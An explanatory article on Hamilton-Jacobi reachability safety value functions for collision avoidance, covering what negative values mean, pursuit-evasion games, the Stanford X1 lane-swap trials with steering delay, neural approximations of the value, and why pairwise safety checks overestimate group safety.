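# Negative safety values in collision avoidance, and collision severity as a cost

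## What a safety value function measures and what a negative value means

A safety value function indicates whether a moving machine, such as a car, ship or drone, can still avoid a collision. It assigns a number to every situation the machine can be in. The number represents the best outcome the machine can guarantee if everyone around it acts as badly as possible. A positive number means the machine has at least one way to stay clear of every obstacle, whatever the others do, and a negative number means it has no way to guarantee this.

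Control engineers often compute the function with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and use it as a filter on an automated vehicle. An ordinary planner drives, and a safety controller takes over as the function's value approaches zero. The method grew out of the study of pursuit. In a 1951 report for the RAND Corporation, the mathematician Rufus Isaacs treated chases as games in which both sides steer continuously instead of taking turns. Weintraub, Pachter and Garcia (2020) call him the father of these "differential games" in *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games*. Many of the early problems had military uses, and the usual goal was to catch something. Collision avoidance is the same problem from the point of view of the party trying to avoid contact.

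### State, control, disturbance and collision set

A car is driving on a straight road with one obstacle ahead. The car's *state* x is the list of numbers that determines what can happen next, here the gap d to the obstacle and the speed v. The *control* u is what the car's computer can choose at each instant, here how hard to brake. The *disturbance* w is every influence on the motion that the computer does not choose, such as wind or, most importantly in traffic, other people. Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2019) treat a robot car and a human-driven car as one system in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*. Their state describes the human's car as seen from the robot's, the robot's steering and braking are the control, and the human's are the disturbance. The model of the vehicles is a rule for how the state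 changes, $\dot{x} = f(x,u,w)$, and every guarantee depends on this model being right.

The *collision set* contains the states in which the car touches or overlaps something it must not touch. *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2020) draws a rectangle around the robot car and counts a collision whenever the other car's position falls inside it. A *boundary function* l(x) gives each individual state a score that is positive outside the collision set, zero at first contact and negative in overlap. This score is usually the distance to the nearest obstacle.

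Distance alone is a poor measure of safety. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, describes a robotic vehicle 2 metres from a large wall and heading towards it at 100 km/h. Its boundary function is still +2 m, but no braking or steering can prevent the collision.

### From one moment to the whole future

The value function V scores the future instead of the present. Follow the car along one possible future and note the lowest value that l reaches. Now let the controller choose its actions to make that lowest value as high as possible, and let the other party choose its own to push it as low as possible. The result is V:

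$$V(x,t)=\min_{w}\;\max_{u}\;\min_{s\in[t,0]}\; l(x(s))$$

*Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2021) defines V in this form and counts time up to zero, so t = −3 means that three seconds remain. Because the innermost operation is a minimum over time, the worst instant determines the score. If a car keeps ten metres of clearance for a minute but overlaps an obstacle for a tenth of a second, its score is the lowest value reached during the overlap. The outer minimum represents the other party's choice. Choi and colleagues also give that party an information advantage by letting it respond at once to the car's present action, though it cannot know the car's future actions.

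The states where V is zero or less form the *backward reachable tube*, meaning all the states from which worst-case behaviour by others can force a collision within the time considered. Some papers call it the backward reachable set, including the one by Leung and colleagues and *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues, 2019). Bajcsy and colleagues count V = 0 as unsafe, while Choi and colleagues count it as safe. The difference matters only when a car just makes contact at its closest approach.

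Some authors use the opposite sign, and when a machine has to reach a target, the same mathematics gives a negative value for success. *Computation of Regions of Attraction for Hybrid Limit Cycles Using Reachability* (2022), a paper on walking robots, uses zero or less for the states from which the robot can reach its target. From here on, a negative value always means unsafe.

### The equation that V satisfies

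No computer can try every manoeuvre against every counter-manoeuvre. Dynamic programming, a technique that works backwards from the end of the horizon, replaces the search with an equation that must hold at every state. It is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality:

$$0=\min\Big\{\,l(x)-V(x,t),\;\; D_tV(x,t)+\max_{u}\min_{w}\nabla V(x,t)\cdot f(x,u,w)\Big\},\qquad V(x,0)=l(x)$$

The condition on the right applies when no time remains. The worst remaining score is then the current one.

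The term l − V is the present clearance minus the smallest clearance from now on. It cannot be negative, because V also covers the present instant, and it is zero when the closest approach is happening now. The walking-robot paper describes the term's effect as making V "memorize" the closest approach along the best trajectory.

In the equation's longer term, ∇V is a list of slopes that show how much V would change if the gap were a little longer or the speed a little higher. Multiplying ∇V by f, the rate at which the state is changing, gives the rate at which V changes as the vehicles move. The controller picks u to make this rate as high as possible, and the other party picks w to make it as low as possible. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) uses the standard name for the result, the Hamiltonian. The other term, D<sub>t</sub>V, is the change in V due to time alone. As the horizon runs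 out, less time remains for a collision, so V at a fixed state can only rise or stay the same. This term is zero when a longer horizon no longer changes V.

The outer minimum of the two terms is zero at every state, so neither term is ever negative and at least one is zero. Either the closest approach is happening now, or V stays constant while both sides act optimally.

The classical method for solving the equation lays a grid over the state space, and *Estimation-Aware Reachability* notes that the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With fifty grid points per variable, a gap and a speed require 2,500 points, but the five variables that Li and colleagues need to describe two cars require more than 300 million. Their computation takes hours, so they run it in advance and store the values and the matching safe actions in a table for the car to use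 while driving.

### A car braking toward a wall

The straight road is simple enough to solve by hand. Let the obstacle be a wall, so that there is no disturbance, and let the car brake at up to a = 8 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road. From speed v it needs v²/(2a) metres to come to rest. Full braking is the best it can do, the gap is smallest at standstill, and therefore

$$V=d-\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 20 m/s (72 km/h) the stopping distance is 25 m. With a gap of 30 m, V is +5 m and the car stops 5 m short of the wall. With a gap of 20 m, V is −5 m. The model contains no crash physics, so the modelled car stops 5 m beyond the face of the wall. A real car would hit the wall at √(20² − 2·8·20) = 8.9 m/s, about 32 km/h.

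| Time under full braking | Speed | Distance still needed to stop | Gap and V, starting from 30 m | Gap and V, starting from 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m/s | 25 m | 30 m, V = +5 m | 20 m, V = −5 m |
| 1 s | 12 m/s | 9 m | 14 m, V = +5 m | 4 m, V = −5 m |
| 2 s | 4 m/s | 1 m | 6 m, V = +5 m | impact at 1.4 s |
| 2.5 s | 0 m/s | 0 m | 5 m, V = +5 m | |

V stays constant under full braking, both in the drive that ends safely and in the one that ends in a collision. V rises by one metre for each extra metre of gap and falls by v/a metres for each extra metre per second of speed. If the car brakes at rate u, the gap shrinks at v and the speed drops at u, so V changes at the rate −v + vu/a. This rate is zero at full braking, where u = a, and negative under weaker braking. A car coasting at 20 m/s loses 20 m of V per second, so it uses up the whole 5 m margin in a quarter of a second.

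The horizon has to be long enough for V to be meaningful. This car takes 2.5 s to stop. Computed over only one second, V would be +4 m for the car with the 20 m gap, because after one second of full braking the car is still 4 m from the wall, even though it is moving at 12 m/s.

### Why V should not fall

The wall example is a special case of a general result. Choi and colleagues show that V never decreases along a trajectory under the optimal control, whatever the disturbance does within its limits. This is because V is the lowest score over all the remaining time under best play. A moment later, the same play covers the same future without its first moment, and removing that moment cannot lower the minimum. V stays constant while the other party does its worst and the closest approach still lies ahead. If the other party does anything milder, V can rise.

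If a car starts with a positive V and applies the optimal control, V should therefore never turn negative. The car does not need to apply that control all the time. Bajcsy and colleagues use a least restrictive controller, which lets the planner use any control while the vehicle is inside the safe set and switches to the optimal avoidance action only at the set's edge. Choi and colleagues report that such switching often makes the ride jerky and is sensitive to numerical errors in the slopes of V.

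The result holds only if the model f describes the real vehicle, the vehicle applies the chosen control when the computer commands it, and the other party stays within the limits the engineer assumed. If V falls below zero even though the controller worked correctly, one of these conditions has failed. A steering delay that the model leaves out would be enough to cause this.

### Negative values with a perfect model

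Even without any modelling error, V can be negative because a collision is already unavoidable. The car 20 m from the wall at 20 m/s crashes even if it brakes perfectly, because of what happened before it reached that state. Roboticists call a state an *inevitable collision state* if every available action from it ends in a collision, given how the obstacles will move. In LaValle's one-dimensional example, the region of such states is just the obstacle itself at zero speed, and it grows with the square of the speed. For the braking car, it extends 6 m in front of the wall at 10 m/s, 25 m at 20 m/s and 100 m at 40 m/s. With room to steer, a vehicle can sometimes swerve around a small obstacle that it could not stop for. Geometry can also make a collision inevitable long before contact. LaValle gives the example of a small aeroplane that flies into a cave of winding corridors. Once it is inside,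 there may be no action that avoids a crash, in which case the states from which it cannot avoid entering the cave are also inevitable collision states.

The set of inevitable collision states depends on a forecast of how the obstacles will move, while the backward reachable tube depends on their worst-case motion. The two sets are the same for a wall, because a wall does not move. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) leaves the disturbance out of V, so its tube is the set of states from which no control can avoid a collision.

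V can also be negative because the other party is so capable that no state is safe. This happens if the wall is replaced with a cart that can roll toward the car at up to 2 m/s, and the car cannot reverse or steer. If the car starts 30 m away, it stops in 2.5 s, and in that time the cart can cover the remaining 5 m. A larger starting gap only delays the collision, so over an unlimited horizon V is negative from every starting point, however well the car brakes.

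Isaacs's best-known example, the homicidal chauffeur game, is a more complex version of this. A driver tries to run down a pedestrian in an endless empty car park. The car is faster but has a minimum turning radius, while the pedestrian can change direction instantly. LaValle, in *Differential Game Theory* (2020), compares the pedestrian to a bullfighter sidestepping a charging bull.

Robertson, in *The Homicidal Chauffeur and Other Games*, solves it with a sort of radar plot fixed to the car. The area just ahead of the car is dangerous. To the left and right lie two safe areas, around the centres of the car's tightest turning circles, which the car cannot turn sharply enough to reach. The pedestrian runs so as to drift toward a safe area, and the driver steers so as to sweep the pedestrian back in front. The outcome depends on two ratios. Let c be the distance at which the car counts as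 having hit the pedestrian, measured in turning radii, and let sin θ be the pedestrian's speed divided by the car's. The driver can always win if

$$c>\theta\sin\theta+\cos\theta-1$$

If the inequality is reversed, the pedestrian can dodge forever unless the car starts too close. For a pedestrian at half the car's speed, the threshold ratio of capture distance to turning radius is about 0.13, so a car with a 6 m turning radius needs a capture distance of just over three quarters of a metre. Above the threshold, the car can catch the pedestrian from any starting position. Starting right beside the car only delays capture, because the driver can pull away and come back. If l is the distance between the two minus the capture distance, V is therefore zero or negative everywhere. Choi and colleagues make the general point that if the safe set is empty, nothing can guarantee safety under the worst-case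 disturbance.

An automated car is usually the one trying to avoid contact. *On the Suicidal Pedestrian Differential Game* (Exarchos, Tsiotras and Pachter, 2014) reverses the roles, so that an agile pursuer tries to reach a vehicle with a limited turning circle. If the pursuer is faster than the vehicle, it succeeds from every starting position. Otherwise, the plane divides into starting positions that lead to capture and positions from which the vehicle can always escape. The line between them is the *barrier*, and the state can cross it only if one of the players makes a mistake. This is the geometric form of the non-decrease result, since a vehicle on the safe side stays there if it plays correctly. The paper's intended applications are ships and air traffic, which have much more room to turn than a car in a lane with kerbs and other cars.

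### A negative value is a conditional prediction

Unless the obstacle is fixed, a negative V predicts a collision only if the other party takes the worst possible action. Consider two cars in one lane, both at 20 m/s and 3 m apart. The rear car can brake at 8 m/s² and the front car at 10 m/s². If the front driver brakes as hard as possible, the front car stops in 20 m and the rear car needs 25 m, even if it reacts instantly, so V is 3 + 20 − 25 = −2 m. But if the front driver keeps going, the cars can travel for an hour without touching. They collide only if the front car brakes harder than about 9.1 m/s². Nearly every such drive ends without a crash, but the negative value is still correct because the rear car can't ensure its own safety by braking and depends on what the front driver does.

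The number of states that count as unsafe thus depends on what the engineer thinks the others might do. Li and colleagues took predicted trajectories of cars at a T-intersection and a roundabout, sorted the accelerations and turning rates into six driving modes such as braking, accelerating and turning left, and computed a separate V for each mode's range of actions. They compared these with a V computed for everything the human driver's car can physically do. In the slice they show, with the human's car at 6 m/s and the robot's at 1 m/s, the tube of unsafe states is largest under the physical limits. It shrinks and shifts to one side when they assume a left turn. V can therefore be negative under one assumption and positive under the other for the same positions of the two cars.

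The smaller tube is only as reliable as the prediction behind it. *Deception in Asymmetric Information Homicidal Chauffeur Game* (Mahapatra, Jha and colleagues, 2025) studies a pedestrian who hides a higher top speed by moving slowly at first, while the driver has to estimate that speed from observation. In the paper's numerical results, this deception delays capture from some starting positions. Road users seldom plan such deception, but the same estimation problem arises because ten seconds of gentle driving do not reveal what a car can do.

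### Whether there is a collision, and how bad it is

Isaacs distinguished games of kind from games of degree. In a *game of kind*, the only issue is whether an event happens. Exarchos and colleagues score their game of kind +1 for escape, −1 for capture and 0 for the borderline case. *Captivity-Escape Games as a Means for Safety in Online Motion Generation* (2025) applies the idea to the safety of robot motion. In its game, one player tries to keep another inside a zone forever, and V is −1 wherever the other can get out in finite time. In a *game of degree*, the payoff runs over a continuous scale, such as the time until capture. The homicidal chauffeur game can be either, since we can ask whether the driver can catch the pedestrian or, if so, how long the pedestrian can avoid capture.

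The sign of a distance-based V indicates whether a collision can be avoided in the worst case, and its size indicates by how much. Positive sizes are useful, since +5 m means five metres of clearance in the worst case. Negative sizes are much less useful, because solid bodies do not pass five metres into each other. For the car and the wall, the impact speed is √(2a|V|). On a dry road, with a = 8 m/s², a V of −5 m means a crash at 8.9 m/s. On a slippery road, with a = 2 m/s², the same V means a crash at 4.5 m/s, with a quarter of the energy. A controller that compared the two states by V alone would rank them as equally bad, which is why some proposals build V from the kinetic energy of the impact instead of distance.

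## The Stanford lane-swap experiments, where the value fell below zero under every controller

In theory, a car with a positive V can stay out of the unsafe states if it applies the optimal avoidance control in time. A group at Stanford University tested this on a full-size automated car, and V fell below zero under every controller they compared. Leung, Schmerling and colleagues reported the first trials in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks* (2018). The longer journal version by Leung and colleagues adds simulations with a wall beside the road and a comparison of safety and efficiency.

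### The task and the cars

In the manoeuvre, called traffic weaving, two cars start side by side in neighbouring lanes and each has to move into the other's lane within a limited time and distance, as when one car joins a motorway while another leaves it. The cars have to come close to each other, and a driver may nudge towards the other lane to show their intention. A safety controller that forbade every close approach would make the task impossible.

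The automated car, X1, is a research vehicle weighing just under two tonnes, with electronically controlled steering, drive and brakes. Satellite and inertial sensors measure its position to within a few centimetres, 100 times a second. In the original task, cars travelled at about 28 m/s, which the group scaled down to about 8 m/s for the test track.

For safety, the other car was virtual at first. A person drove it with a joystick, and X1's computer received its exact position and speed. The driver could be careless and swerve blindly towards X1. In later trials, the human drove a real one-tenth-scale radio-controlled car with a mast that X1's laser scanners could detect, and X1 had to estimate the car's motion from noisy measurements. These trials ran at about 4 m/s, close to the limit for a small car with a mast in the track's crosswinds.

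X1's software has two layers. A planner uses a probabilistic model of human driving to choose a path about three times a second. A tracking controller then works out the steering and the drive or brake force 100 times a second. The planner treats safety as one cost among several, so the group built the safety guarantee into the faster layer.

### Seven variables on a coarse grid

The state consists of the human car's position relative to X1 (two numbers), its relative heading, its speed, and X1's forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn. The boundary function is the distance between rectangles drawn around the two cars, negative when they overlap, so V is in metres.

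Leung and colleagues gave both cars the same limits on power, steering and friction, so a hostile driver who starts far enough away can never catch X1. The set of unsafe states therefore stops growing as the horizon gets longer, which allowed them to use a single V for an unlimited horizon. Real cars differ in power and grip, and they acknowledge that for unequal cars the guarantee might hold only for a limited time.

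The grid has 13 points for each of the two position variables and 9 for each of the other five, almost ten million in all. It is still coarse, with neighbouring points 2.5 m apart lengthwise, 0.8 m apart sideways and 22.5° apart in heading. The controller interpolates between them. The journal version gives a computing time of about 70 hours on an eight-core processor. Leung and colleagues had reported about 16 hours for the same grid in 2018, on a somewhat faster chip.

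### Three controllers and one constraint

The comparison starts from an ordinary tracking controller that uses model predictive control. Every hundredth of a second, it plans the steering and force for the next two seconds, applies the first step and plans again. The *tracking-only* version follows the planner's path and does not use V.

When V drops to the safety buffer ε, which the group set at 0.05 m, the *switching* controller stops following the path and applies the optimal avoidance control.

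The group's own proposal, *constrained tracking*, rests on the observation that the optimal avoidance control is often not the only safe one. When V is at or below ε, the car continues to follow the path as closely as it can, but it may use only controls that satisfy

$$\min_{w}\;\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x,u,w)\;\ge\;0$$

The left side is the rate at which V changes if the human does the worst thing possible. The constraint therefore lets X1 choose any steering and braking that keep V from falling.

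To solve the planning problem 100 times a second, the optimiser needs constraints that are linear in the controls. The group therefore approximated the condition around the current controls and added a slack variable σ:

$$M\cdot u+b\;\ge\;-\sigma,\qquad \sigma\ge 0$$

M is how much each control affects the rate of change of V, and b is the part of that rate that the controls don't affect. For the car braking towards a wall, V changes at the rate −v + vu/a, so M is v/a and b is −v. At 20 m/s, with a maximum deceleration of 8 m/s², the constraint becomes 2.5u − 20 ≥ −σ. Full braking satisfies it with σ = 0. If the brakes can deliver only 4 m/s² at that moment, σ has to be at least 10, which means V falls by at least 10 m per second.

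Without slack, the optimiser would have no solution in such a moment and the car would get no command. Leung and colleagues penalise slack heavily. In a single time step, letting V fall at 0.1 m/s adds the same penalty as being about 7 m off the planned path. But the penalty still allows V to fall, and the theoretical guarantee no longer applies once σ is above zero.

Forbidding any fall in V would be needlessly strict far from danger, which is why such filters usually act only near the boundary, according to *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026). A newer vehicle filter, in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026), uses a sliding limit instead of a fixed buffer. V may shrink by at most a set fraction in each step and may not go below zero. With that filter's setting, V could fall at up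 to 1.5 m/s when it is 0.5 m, but only at up to 0.15 m/s when it is 0.05 m.

### How far V fell

With the cars side by side at 8 m/s, the safety value V was about 0.5 m. When the human driver cut into X1's path, V dropped to about −0.3 m within a few tenths of a second. The researchers examined one drive under constrained tracking and another under switching. For each drive, they also simulated all three controllers from the moment V first fell below 0.05 m, keeping the planned path fixed. V went negative every time. It also dipped briefly below zero in the trials with the radio-controlled car.

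X1 nevertheless avoided a collision. The predicted overlap of 30 cm assumed the human would steer as skilfully as possible to cause a crash, which the human did not do. The paper describes this number as hard to interpret as a measure of danger and suggests basing V on kinetic energy instead.

Most of the first part of the drop is unsurprising, because above 0.05 m neither safety controller was active and X1 was simply following its path while the other car came closer. Only the fall from 0.05 m to −0.3 m contradicted the theory, because the safety controllers were already acting by then.

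To compare the controllers, Leung and colleagues defined two safety scores. Worst-case safety is the lowest V during the interaction. Total safety also takes account of how long V stays negative:

$$S_{\text{total}}=\int_0^T \min\{V(x(t)),\,0\}\,dt$$

Half a second at −0.3 m gives a total of −0.15 metre-seconds, as does a second and a half at −0.1 m. Both scores are calculated from V, whose accuracy is in question, so they are better for ranking the controllers than for judging how dangerous a drive was.

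Efficiency is one minus the car's acceleration in units of gravity, averaged over the drive, as a stand-in for comfort and control effort. Steady braking at 8 m/s² scores about 0.18. Worst-case efficiency uses the strongest acceleration of the drive. (The printed formula takes a maximum where this description requires a minimum.)

| Controller | Response once V reached the buffer | Safety | Efficiency |
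|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking only | Followed the path and did not react to the other car | Lowest, and varied widely between trials | Highest |
| Constrained tracking | Swerved and braked moderately, enough to stop the fall in V | Almost equal to switching | Almost equal to tracking only |
| Switching | Braked hard and swerved far outside the lane | Highest | Lowest |

Constrained tracking therefore gave most of the safety of switching with much gentler driving. The tracking-only scores depended mainly on what the human happened to do.

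### Steering that takes two seconds

The group attributes the negative values mainly to a mismatch between X1 and the model used to compute V. In that model, the robot car could choose any steering angle and any force at each instant, within its limits, but X1's front wheels can't jump from one angle to another. A full sweep from one side to the other takes about two seconds according to the journal version, though Leung and colleagues put it at about one second in 2018. The limits listed in the journal version, 18° to each side and just under 20° per second, give 1.8 seconds.

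In 0.3 seconds, X1 could turn its wheels by about 6°, a third of the angle that the computation of V assumed they could turn instantly. If V fell by 0.8 m in about that time, it crossed the 5 cm buffer in roughly 0.02 seconds, during which the wheels could turn by less than half a degree. The tracking controller accounted for the steering rate limit, although the computation of V did not. When the constraint required more steering than the car could deliver, the optimiser had to use slack, and V fell.

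In the braking example, with the car at 20 m/s and V at +5 m, brakes that respond a quarter of a second late use up the whole margin. If they respond half a second late, V has fallen to −5 m by the time the car starts braking, and the car hits the wall even though the computer commanded full braking while V was still positive. Brakes that build up evenly to full force over half a second use up 4.9 m of the margin.

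The remedy in this example is to include the delay τ in the model:

$$V=d-v\tau-\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

With a quarter-second delay, V is zero from the start, and the controller would have had to brake earlier to keep any margin. For X1, the equivalent is to make the steering angle part of the state. The paper suggests this, along with a matching variable for the human car's rate of turn. With nine grid points for each new variable, an eight-variable model would need a grid 9 times the original size, and a nine-variable model would need one 81 times the size. If computing time grew in proportion, 70 hours would become 26 days and then almost eight months.

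The second variable would correct an error in the opposite direction. The model lets the human car change the curvature of its path instantly, which no real car can do. The group accepted this as a cautious simplification that saved a variable. The model therefore overstates how quickly both cars can maneuver. The error for X1 raises V and the error for the human car lowers it, but they may not cancel, so a V of −0.3 m doesn't establish whether a real driver could have forced a crash at that moment.

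The coarse grid may also have contributed. The buffer is less than a sixteenth of the sideways distance between grid points, and the slopes of V used by the controller also come from this grid. The linear approximation of the constraint introduces further error because it can allow controls that the exact condition would exclude. The group kept this error small by limiting how much the controls could change between steps, and they applied the constraint to the next three steps, although in theory one is enough.

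The trials do not show which of these causes was responsible. But V also fell below zero in the simulations, which had no wind or sensor noise, and the simulated drives agreed fairly well with the real ones. This suggests errors in calculating V more than anything unusual about the test track.

### Why a larger buffer did not help

Leung and colleagues concluded that adjusting ε to start steering earlier could not solve the problem of steering delay. To give the steering time to catch up, they would have needed a buffer of more than 0.5 m, but V is only about 0.5 m when the cars drive normally side by side. The safety constraint would have been active from the start and pushed X1 out of its lane, even with a considerate driver in the other car, which would have made the lane swap impossible.

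Even the 5 cm buffer sometimes caused this. In one simulation, the human car stayed in its lane, slightly off-centre towards X1, and X1 swerved away. It swerved because the modelled human can turn instantly, which makes a car alongside count as a threat from much farther away. A buffer adds the same distance everywhere, so it can't make V stricter about X1's steering without also making it stricter about the human's.

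### Swerving off the road

In some of the faster trials, X1 avoided the other car by swerving smoothly and completely out of the lanes. The model contained only two cars, so V was the same whether there was a field or a concrete barrier beside the road. The group then simulated a road with a wall and compared two ways of avoiding it. They started the human car inside X1's unsafe set so that X1 would swerve at once.

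They first computed a separate V for X1 and the wall, which took about 40 minutes, and applied the same kind of constraint. X1 did not react to the wall until this second V reached the buffer. It then braked almost to a standstill and eventually turned its wheels to the limit. This method normally responds this late, because V is calculated on the assumption that the car can and will use its most extreme manoeuvre at the last moment.

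When the controller instead limited X1's sideways position at every step of the two-second plan, X1 steered smoothly back onto the road. With no wall constraint, it left the road on one side and overshot on the other as it hurried to its target lane. The authors recommend position limits for fixed obstacles, since a wall's future position is known and the car can spread its response over the whole plan.

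The same approach failed against a moving car in another simulation, where the group set the position limits by assuming that the human would keep the same speed and heading. The human curved into X1's lane and the cars collided. Constrained tracking, with position limits for the wall only, avoided both the car and the wall. The group kept the human and the wall in separate calculations because a joint one would have been too large. This shortcut becomes riskier with several vehicles.

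### Faster solvers and the limit on model size

Faster computers have reduced the computing time added by a steering variable less than one might expect. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) presents a grid solver for graphics processors that is fast enough to recompute V while a robot moves. It solves a standard problem with two aircraft and three state variables in 9 milliseconds on a grid with 51 points per variable. A chase with four variables takes 220 milliseconds with the same number of points per variable, or 16 milliseconds with 31.

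This speed helps with one kind of model mismatch, an unexpectedly slippery road. A car could recompute V for the actual grip, whereas a stored table would still be based on the grip that the engineers expected. Weekly and Bayen list this as a future application and have not tested it in a car.

Their solver handles at most four variables, and they write that "we only move the constants", meaning that the computation still grows exponentially with the number of variables. A grid with seven variables and 31 points for each would have 27.5 billion points. Storing V once in single precision would take 110 gigabytes, and their graphics card has 20. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) puts the practical limit for accurate grid solutions at fewer than six variables, which X1's model already exceeded.

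For larger models, researchers now train neural networks to approximate V. DeepReach, introduced in 2021, does this without a grid, by testing a network at randomly chosen states and adjusting it to reduce the error in the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) uses a different training method and handles up to 80 variables, and *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) handles up to 40. Both figures come from an artificial network problem, which Feng and colleagues chose because its structure allows an exact solution for comparison. Both groups also solved problems with a 13-variable quadrotor drone, so a two-car model with eight or nine variables is now feasible.

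### The errors of a learned V

A trained network satisfies the equation only approximately. If the learned V is too low, the car brakes or swerves unnecessarily, and if it is too high, some unsafe states count as safe. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConDR* that DeepReach penalises both errors equally. In a six-variable problem with two aircraft, they found that DeepReach's V was too high in about half of all states and classified 1.2% of the unsafe states as safe.

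Their own method penalises overestimates of V more heavily than underestimates and is designed to produce a V slightly below the true one. It reduced the share of unsafe states classified as safe to 0.06%, but raised the share of safe states classified as unsafe from 0.3% to 0.65%.

Small percentages of error can still lead to many collisions, because a hostile pursuer steers towards the states where the errors occur. Givens and colleagues started simulated aircraft from states that the exact solution showed to be safe and let each learned V decide when to take over from a pilot flying straight ahead. Against a trained adversary in the six-variable problem, 16% collided without any filter, 9.8% with DeepReach and 7.8% with the new method. The filter's model of the aircraft was exact, with no steering delay, so model mismatch cannot explain these collisions. In the three-variable version,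 against a pursuer that simply turned towards its target, the rates were 17.8%, 4.6% and zero.

A buffer works here too, but as on X1, it makes the filter intervene more often. In the three-variable problem, the older methods reached zero collisions only when the filter stepped in at V = 0.03 or higher, and the filter then intervened 60 to 80% more often than the new method did without a buffer.

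Overall accuracy can be misleading because a filter acts near V = 0, so errors there matter most. *HJ-Gauss* (2026), which estimates V by random sampling, has its largest errors near the edge of the set, where V is steepest. Lee and colleagues found that measures based on the volume of the safe set can miss errors at its boundary.

One way to correct a learned V is to test it on many simulated drives and lower it by a safety allowance. Kim, Sharpless and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability Barrier Networks*, did this for three small robot cars. Before the correction, 0.8% to 2.2% of simulated runs began in a supposedly safe state and ended in a collision. After it, none did, but in 7% to 16% of runs the corrected V rejected a starting state from which the cars stayed clear of each other. The guarantee is statistical and applies only to situations like those in the tests. Solanki, Vertovec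 and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, aim for a stricter guarantee by using logic solvers to bound the network's error over the whole region of interest and retraining it on any counterexamples.

All these checks compare the network with the equation, which still contains the engineer's model of the car. Givens and colleagues also address errors in that model. They train the network to achieve a margin ε (a different quantity from X1's buffer), and they prove that if it does so everywhere, V remains safe as long as its real rate of change differs from the modelled rate by no more than ε. In simulations, they made the pursuer faster and the fleeing aircraft slower than the model assumed. Collision rates stayed level until the fractional speed error was about as large as ε, which they varied up to 0.10.

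X1's steering error was much larger than that. Its V fell at roughly 2 to 3 m per second, and a margin of that size could lower V by 2 to 3 m for every second of horizon. The cars had only half a metre to spare when they were side by side.

Feng and colleagues dealt with a delay on real hardware by training their filter against disturbances that push the car sideways and weaken its controls. Their small car responded about 50 milliseconds late but still completed ten laps of an unfamiliar track without hitting the boundary, at an average of 1.07 m/s. Without the filter, it hit the boundary three times in the first lap. At 1.07 m/s, a car travels about 5 cm during the delay, compared with a metre at 20 m/s. The track also had no other cars.

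In *Reachability-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance in Human-Machine Shared Control*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) learn V from recorded driving instead of a hand-written vehicle model. They use more than 300 avoidance manoeuvres by four drivers in a real car, so the recordings include any delays in the car. But their state has only six variables (position, heading, forward and sideways speed, and rate of turn) and leaves out the steering angle. A car with its wheels already turned away from an obstacle can therefore get the same V as one with its wheels still turned towards it.

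## Several vehicles at once, where each pair is safe but the group is not

The Stanford group calculated separate values for the human's car and the wall, and engineers usually treat traffic with many vehicles the same way. They compute a *pairwise value* for the car and each neighbour, and take the lowest as the safety of the whole situation. The *joint value*, computed for the car and all its neighbours at once, can be much lower.

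### One metre of room on each side

Suppose three cars drive side by side at the same speed, with 1 m between the middle car and each neighbour. All three can move sideways at up to 1 m/s, and traffic ahead and behind keeps the middle car from escaping by braking or accelerating. The boundary function is the gap to the nearest neighbour.

If only the left neighbour is present, it steers towards the middle car at 1 m/s, the middle car moves away at 1 m/s, and the gap stays at 1 m for ever. The pairwise value is +1 m, and by symmetry the right neighbour's value is the same.

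If both neighbours now steer inwards, the two gaps, which total 2 m, shrink by a combined 2 m every second whatever the middle car does, because moving away from one neighbour brings it closer to the other by the same amount. If it stays in the centre, both neighbours hit it after 1 s. If it moves away from one neighbour at full speed, it hits the other after 0.5 s. Over a horizon of T seconds, the joint value is therefore 1 − T metres, which is zero at 1 s and −1 m at 2 s. Both pairwise values remain at +1 m over any horizon.

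The same relation holds for any number of vehicles. With l<sub>j</sub> as the boundary function for neighbour j and V<sub>j</sub> as the pairwise value,

$$V_{\text{joint}}=\min_{w}\max_{u}\min_{j}\min_{s}\,l_j\;\;\le\;\;\min_{j}\,\min_{w}\max_{u}\min_{s}\,l_j=\min_j V_j$$

On the left-hand side, the car must choose one response u that works against all its neighbours. On the right-hand side, it may choose a different response for each neighbour, so the minimum can combine values that require the car to swerve left and right at the same time. The two sides are equal when a single manoeuvre works against every threat, for example when all the threats come from the left. Otherwise the shortcut overestimates safety, so it can classify an unsafe state as safe but never the reverse.

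The shortcut is still used because modelling all the cars together takes too many variables. A pair of cars in a simple model needs five, and each additional car adds three, two for its position and one for its speed. A car with two neighbours therefore needs eight variables, which means more than 850 billion grid points at 31 points per variable, and a car with six neighbours needs twenty variables.

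*DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) uses a neural network to find the unsafe states that the pairwise shortcut misses. Its nine-variable example has one pursuer and two evaders. The pursuer wins if any two of the three vehicles collide, so it can herd one evader into the other. From one of the missed states, the pursuer made the evaders collide even though both steered as well as they could and the pairwise values had shown no danger. When the vehicles started just outside this unsafe region, the evaders barely escaped. The network only approximates V, so the exact edge of the region is less certain than its existence.

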